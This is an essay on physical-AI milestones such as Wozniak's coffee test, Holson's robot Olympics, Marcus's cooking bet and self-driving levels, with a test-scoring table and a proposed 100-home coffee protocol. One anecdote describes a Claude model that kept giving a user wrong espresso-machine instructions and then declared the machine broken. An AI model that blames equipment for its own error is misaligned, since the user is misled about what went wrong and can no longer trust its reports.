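Andrej Karpathy guessed that Tesla took around two years to gain each nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures. The driving trend, in which failures halve every 20 months, implies five and a half years for the same cut, because it takes about 3.3 halvings. Both figures concern Tesla, yet they differ by a factor of nearly three, so neither is a good basis for forecasting.

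METR (2026) re-estimated the software trend with a revised set of tasks and again found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. But these newer measurements mostly use tasks from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the driving estimate still relies on owners' reports from 2025 and earlier.

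### The order so far

Some physical skills arrived before some intellectual ones, while others have yet to arrive. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, before any AI could reliably write a school essay, and by 2024 it had one in San Francisco that Brooks had not expected until the 2030s. AI agents that often finish a day's worth of skilled programming came later, as did AI proofs of famous conjectures. No robot can yet handle objects dependably in unfamiliar homes, and no car can drive itself everywhere.

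The best evidence from the order in which abilities arrived comes from a few weeks in autumn 2026. In September and October, the best systems in the RoboColosseum test completed no more than 13% of any category of newly invented robot tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, so it would have been wrong to infer from clumsy robots that great mathematics was decades away. The absence of a capable household robot is therefore very weak evidence that AI is far from doing most intellectual work.

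Part of the contrast comes from different standards of success. A system that fails a thousand times before finding a correct proof has still succeeded, because checking a proof takes little effort, whereas a car has to drive nearly every mile correctly the first time. Even in software, models can sometimes do much more than they can do reliably. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April 2026, the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time took a person about an hour and a half.

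Perception may also be a separate weakness. In METR's 2025 comparison, time horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, and in one sample of failures, more than 75% involved a click in the wrong place. A kitchen robot has the same trouble, but the objects around it move and it can't simply undo a mistake. However, METR found that horizons for screen work were growing about as fast as the others, though from a lower starting point, so the weakness may not last.

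How easily AI can get feedback on a task may matter more than whether the task is physical. METR notes that reinforcement learning easily improves performance on tasks that take little time and effort to run and score. Proofs and programs meet this condition, but a robot needs minutes for each attempt, and someone has to reset the room afterwards. METR also points out that its benchmarks mostly leave out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. If slow, laborious feedback is the obstacle, AI might be poor at managing people for some of the same reasons it is poor at housework. Progress in manipulation would then also be some evidence about AI's ability to do that kind of desk work, which progress in mathematics would not be.

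### Three explanations of the gap

Moravec's view implies that physical skill is a late sign of progress towards general AI, because perception and movement are the hardest abilities to reproduce. Brooks reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by arguing that general AI ought to be able to drive, so it can't arrive before self-driving cars do. He cited Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's car project, who expected driverless cars to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years", and concluded that general AI must be at least that far off.

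The logic is sound if general AI includes driving, but the date was doubtful from the start. A commenter pointed out that Urmson had also forecast small deployments within five years, which is roughly what happened. Brooks replied that he meant Level 5. No Level 5 car exists, so his bound still holds. It implies that general AI has not arrived as long as cars can't drive everywhere, but it doesn't indicate how soon general AI will follow once they can. Manipulation fits the late-indicator view well so far, but Level 4 driving does not, since it came before the mathematics.

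Another view is that physical skill develops separately from general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this approach by defining general AI by non-physical tasks alone, and the median expert on its panel expects it in 2050. Brooks's newer writing also tends towards this view, because he attributes robots' limits more to hands, touch and the wrong training data than to a lack of intelligence. The main evidence against a full separation is the success of two general models against specialised robot models in RoboColosseum.

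The third possibility is that the gap is real but temporary, because AI will soon take over AI research and solve robotics along with everything else. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave an "about even chance" that a similar argument is broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. People who take this idea seriously tend to look for signs of it in programming. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), coding ability was the most concrete near-term sign that researchers named. One would be persuaded by 10,000 lines of code without an error, and another by a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. On this view, household robots are the wrong sign to wait for, because they would be among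 the results of automated AI research.

Automated research would help robotics only to the extent that slow research is holding it back. Suppose a good household robot is ten years of work away, half of it software and half of it building hardware and running trials in real homes. If AI made the software work ten times faster and didn't speed up the rest, the robot would still take five and a half years. If software were 90% of the work, it would take less than two. Nobody knows the true share. Simulation could shrink the physical part, but showing that a robot is reliable in hundreds of different homes would still require trials in those homes.

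## Proposed milestone tests and whether they have been met

Forecasts of a "capable household robot" or "human-level driving" are unclear because these phrases can describe very different events, so several people have proposed concrete tests. By December 2026, robots had passed most of the narrow tests, some within months of their being proposed, but had not yet passed the broad ones.

### The coffee test

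The best-known test for a household robot, making a cup of coffee, began as a prediction that no robot would ever do it. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, told a Brazilian magazine that robots would each master a single skill, but that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He thought a person needed 10 or 20 years of life to learn everything involved, such as how to find the kitchen in a strange house, and that nobody could program it. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post that quotes the interview, argued that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had done the learning for it, and that programmers could do the same for coffee.

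J. Storrs Hall turned the prediction into a test for a workshop on general AI in Tennessee in 2009, and described it in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. A nearly identical version appeared in a journal article by Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. It goes as follows:

1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or flat. It rings or knocks, explains itself, and enters when the householder invites it in.
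2. It finds the kitchen and the coffee-making supplies and equipment there.
3. It makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.

The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection to the team and no special knowledge of robots.

Some other versions of the coffee test are easier. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* requires the machine to "enter an average American home and figure out how to make coffee", which leaves out the conversation, the householder's taste and the other room. Assembly Magazine reported that Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house in Silicon Valley, but a developer could prepare for that one house. An investor's blog post, Gunz (2026), *The robot coffee test*, is stricter and requires the robot to succeed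 in three unfamiliar home-like places without mistakes. It gives 2034 as the median expert forecast for a pass, but doesn't name the experts.

Hall himself noted that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but that it would be much cheaper to exploit a loophole by building a coffeemaker into the robot. He concluded that general learning was the only economical way to pass honestly. Adams and colleagues therefore thought that cheating would be extremely difficult. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2012, because a company can pay people to steer robots through coffee-making in thousands of kitchens and train a model on the recordings. A robot trained this way might pass the test but be unable to do other kitchen tasks, such as making toast.

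No robot had publicly passed the full test by December 2026, but robots have done several parts of it. Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot, Memo, has made espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View (TechSpot), though not in a stranger's home. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra directed a humanoid around a kitchen that was new to the robot, using ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons, and fetched medicine from a place it remembered. These are two demonstrations, and neither involved pouring hot water. But Hall thought the major advance would be coordinating many abilities towards one overall goal, and the HomeBody system did some of that.

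In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, the LessWrong user philh tested the planning without a robot by following instructions from a language model that saw his flat only in photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got him to a cup of coffee, but with a lot of unofficial help. It mistook a thermos mug for a cafetière and never asked to see the counter where the kettle stood. Commenters reported trying newer models in their own homes. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, and GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one small lapse, in a home where the kitchen was next to the front door. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed badly, and one Claude model repeatedly told the user to press the wrong button on an espresso machine, then concluded that the machine was broken.

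These anecdotes come from different homes, so they are no basis for ranking the models. They suggest that the best models of 2026 can sometimes do the planning for the coffee test, but they don't show that a robot could carry it out, because the human did all the grasping and pouring and made sense of vague instructions.

### A competent cook and a model Ferrari

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that general AI would not exist by 2029. One of its five conditions extended Wozniak's idea. Marcus predicted in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that AI would not be able to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". Wadhwa joined the bet and helped raise the stake from $100,000 to $500,000. He and Marcus described the kitchen as "any old random kitchen" (Wadhwa, 2022).

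The cooking condition is much harder than making coffee, because a cook has to prepare many dishes and a machine built for only one would not be enough. It is also vaguer, since Marcus did not define "competent" or say how many kitchens or meals the test would cover. Musk's side could win the bet without a robot cook, because AI has to meet only three of the five conditions. The other four are all desk work, where AI has advanced fastest: understanding films, understanding novels, writing long programs without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

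Nobody has come close to meeting the kitchen condition. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that the gap between demonstrations and the full task was wider in cooking than in any other household job it examined. Robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad. These findings date from February 2026 and the field moves quickly, but a robot would have had to improve enormously since then to work as a cook.

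The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on when the first general AI system will be announced. It requires a single system that passes a long Turing test, does well on tests of knowledge and programming, and has general robotic abilities. The robotics test is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. In mid-2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The site's question about "weakly general" AI, which includes no robot task, had a median of September 2027. The two questions also differ in other conditions, so the robot task can't explain the whole three-year gap.

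Rivière and Denain's findings on flat-pack furniture suggest how far robots were from assembling the model Ferrari. The closest robot they found could position planks while a person did all the screwing. But the Metaculus condition has a large loophole, since one successful demonstration is enough and the developer can practise on the same kit. A robot that assembled the Ferrari once after a thousand rehearsals would satisfy the robotic part of the question, but this would be very little evidence that it could handle unfamiliar objects.

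### Holson's household Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson filmed himself in a silver suit doing 15 chores, and offered medals to the first robots that could do the same. Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, chose tasks to defeat the usual method, in which a person steers a robot through a short activity hundreds of times and a network learns to imitate the recordings. Robots trained like this had little sense of force or touch and were accurate only to about 1 to 3 centimetres. The five gold-medal tasks were:

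- going through a self-closing door that opens towards the robot
- hanging up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out
- using a key from a keyring dropped into the robot's hand
- peeling an orange without tools
- washing grease off a pan with a sponge.

The robot had to be a general-purpose machine running autonomously, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson. Entrants had to send an uncut video at normal speed. They did not have to show the robot working in a new place or report its failures.

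Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence trained its π0.6 model on a set of these tasks, one at a time, using under nine hours of data for most of them. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) claims gold for the door, key and pan tasks, and silver in the other two events for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. The gripper was too wide for the shirt sleeve. The robot peeled an orange with a metal tool, but the company did not count this. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, while the company's own page shows ten, excluding the orange.

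The average success rate was 52%, so the robots were far from dependable. A vision-language model given the same task training, but without π0.6's earlier training on robot data, never succeeded. Its average progress on the tasks was 9%, compared with 72% for π0.6. Earlier training on other tasks evidently made it possible to learn the new ones from a few hours of data. Holson had expected inserting keys and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, and was surprised that the robots did both using only cameras.

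The results are much weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in new places. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. A reader of Holson's newsletter objected that a developer with enough good demonstrations could overfit a model to most tasks like these.

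### Human-level driving, read two ways

Etzioni proposed "human-level driving" as a "canary", an early sign of progress towards general AI. If this means driving as safely as humans in the areas and conditions where the cars operate, Waymo has largely met it. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets, but they have not driven enough miles to show the same for deaths.

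If "reliable self-driving cars" means cars that can drive as well as a human anywhere, which is roughly SAE International's Level 5, none exist. Marcus guaranteed in 2022 that Tesla would not ship a Level 5 car that year or the next, and he was right.

The second reading is closer to the article reprinted in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, because Etzioni did not count a lower accident rate as the warning sign. But his example of a hard case was a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, which can happen in any operating domain. This suggests a third reading, that a car must handle unusual events as sensibly as a person does on whatever roads it uses. The cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in November 2026 did not meet that standard either.

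Others who proposed household tests saw driving as a weaker sign of progress towards general AI. Hall wrote in 2009 that engineers were getting close to implementing "any well-specified human skill, such as driving a car", and he wanted a test that this kind of engineering could not pass. Marcus told Musk that a domestic robot would need AI "way beyond" what a car needs, because homes vary more than roads do.

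A car that drove well in a new city without a map would answer part of that objection. Waymo maps each city first, and the Teslas that handled Chinese roads without Chinese training data had drivers supervising them. Waymo therefore has better evidence of safety, while Tesla has better evidence that its cars can handle unfamiliar places, and no company has yet shown both in the same cars.

The number of cities a company serves is a poor measure of how much preparation each one takes. If 500 people prepare five cities one year and 2,000 people prepare 20 the next, the service is growing quickly, but each city still takes 100 people. A useful account would give, for each city, the hours of mapping, the test miles with a person at the wheel, the amount of local data used in training, and the number of software changes made only for that city. If those figures fell towards zero while crash rates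 stayed low, the skill would be general. Driving in a country with different signs and on the other side of the road would be a harder test.

### Scoring the tests

The table scores each test from 0 to 2 on five properties. A 2 means:

- **New setting:** the machine has to work somewhere that its developer neither chose nor prepared.
- **Trials:** there are enough to estimate a failure rate.
- **Help:** the rules exclude human help beyond answers that a stranger could give.
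- **Evaluator:** an outsider runs the test, rather than judging the developer's evidence.
- **Breadth:** a special-purpose machine could not pass.

A property scores 0 if the wording doesn't specify it. The scores for safe driving describe the evidence from Waymo. The last two rows cover the 2026 studies that tested robots in unfamiliar places.

| Test | New setting | Trials | Help | Evaluator | Breadth | Total | Status in December 2026 |
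| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee, 2012 version | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Not passed |
| Coffee, three homes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Not passed |
| Cook in any kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Not passed |
| Metaculus model car | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Not passed |
| Holson's first 15 tasks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Mostly passed |
| Safe driving in an operating domain | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Passed for injuries on city streets |
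| Level 5 driving | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | No such car |
| New city without a map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Not shown without supervision |
| Figure's 30 homes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 56% success |
| RoboColosseum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 13% at best |

The scores are judgements, and adding them treats the five properties as equally important, which they probably aren't. Even so, the two tests that machines have mostly passed score 0 for new settings. None of the famous tests scores above 5, because their inventors described a task but not the conditions. RoboColosseum, which few people outside robotics have heard of, is a much better test than any of them.

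### A full protocol for the coffee test

The coffee test can be repaired. Three homes are too few, since a robot that succeeds 70% of the time would pass a three-home test about a third of the time. Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old with a week's practice could make coffee in the vast majority of homes, which suggests requiring a success rate above 90%. The following rules would do that:

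1. **Homes.** An organisation with no stake in the result picks 100 homes at random from volunteers in several countries. The developer learns nothing about them beforehand. At least a quarter have no coffee machine, only a kettle and a pot or filter.
2. **Attempts.** The robot makes one attempt in each home, with the same software throughout. It has to use the householder's own coffee and equipment.
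3. **Task.** The householder chooses how to have the coffee, and the robot serves it in another room.
4. **Time.** The robot has 30 minutes. One commenter on philh's post guessed that an experienced person would need about seven in a strange house, and Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people.
5. **Help.** The householder may answer questions and point, but may not open, move or fetch anything. The testers control the robot's internet connection, so that nobody can steer or advise it from a distance. If anyone touches the robot or stops it for safety, the attempt fails.
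6. **Pass mark.** The robot may fail in no more than four homes. Breaking something, making a dangerous mistake or leaving the kettle on counts as a failure.

With four failures in 100, the testers could be more than 95% confident that the true success rate in homes like these was above 90%. This pass mark is strict, since a robot with a true success rate of 95% would pass only 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 98% would pass 95% of the time. A stranger should also try to make coffee in each home, and the testers should replace any home where the stranger fails, since some kitchens will have no coffee.

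The rule about the internet connection matters because a person may be controlling the robot remotely. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reports that in August 2026 a San Francisco woman hired a $30-an-hour humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics and thought it did a solid job, but a person was operating it remotely. That robot might do well on the original coffee test, which rules out physical help but doesn't mention remote control. A fixed robot barista can also serve coffee all day without being a general-purpose robot. The owner of one in New York told Fortune (2023) that without people to support it, "there is nothing we can do".

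Passing this protocol would show that a robot can reliably do one job in homes nobody had prepared for it, which no robot has yet shown for any chore. It would not show that the robot could do other jobs, because a company might have spent years collecting data on coffee. To check this, the testers could ask each householder to choose another half-hour chore after the coffee, show the robot how to do it once, and then put everything back for the robot to try. If a robot made coffee in 97 homes but managed only five of the second chores, its skill would be specific to coffee. Managing 70 of them would be strong evidence of the general learning that Hall wanted to detect, and so of progress towards general AI.

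An hour-long visit can't show whether a robot can keep adapting over time. Rodney Brooks has suggested imagining a robot that cares for an elderly person. It would have to learn the peculiarities of that person and their home, and keep adapting as the person aged (Brooks).

A failure would be harder to interpret than a pass. A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that general AI could exist by 2029 and still fail the kitchen test because nobody had built a dexterous enough body. A skilled operator should also control the same robot through the task in 30 of the homes, to check whether its body caused the failure.

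### Do people move the tests once machines pass them?

AI researchers often complain that sceptics invent a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one. Holson's second set of challenges looks like a clear example. It came out soon after robots had completed most of the first set, and it includes separating an egg, hammering a nail and putting on a duvet cover. Marcus also tightened his bet in June 2024, two years after offering it, by requiring a single system to meet the three conditions.

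But people also make tests easier. In the second round, Holson dropped the rule against speeding up the video, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to obey it (*Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*). Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage left physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of a later bet so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware (Marcus, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*). *How to test for artificial general intelligence* says that businesses claiming to be close to general AI usually justify the claim by setting a much lower bar than the public has in mind.

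Changing a test is reasonable when a pass exposes a weakness in it. Some commenters thought the robots in Holson's first round had waved a sponge without cleaning much, so he now requires them to remove every trace of a ketchup spill. Marcus's change is also defensible, since three separate programs would hardly count as general. However, it would have been better to include it in the original bet.

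People are bound to find such weaknesses, because they choose tests by thinking about humans. A person who can fit a key into one lock can nearly always work a different lock, but a robot may not be able to. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks told Scientific American that when a machine does one thing well, people are fooled into assuming it has a human's general competence.

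It is unfair to change the test and then ignore that robots passed the original. When robots do something much sooner than expected, either they are improving faster than people thought or the task was easier than it looked, and usually both are partly true. An early pass should therefore still count as some evidence of faster progress. Holson awarded the medals, wrote that robots had finished nearly everything about a year and three months earlier than he expected, and cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.
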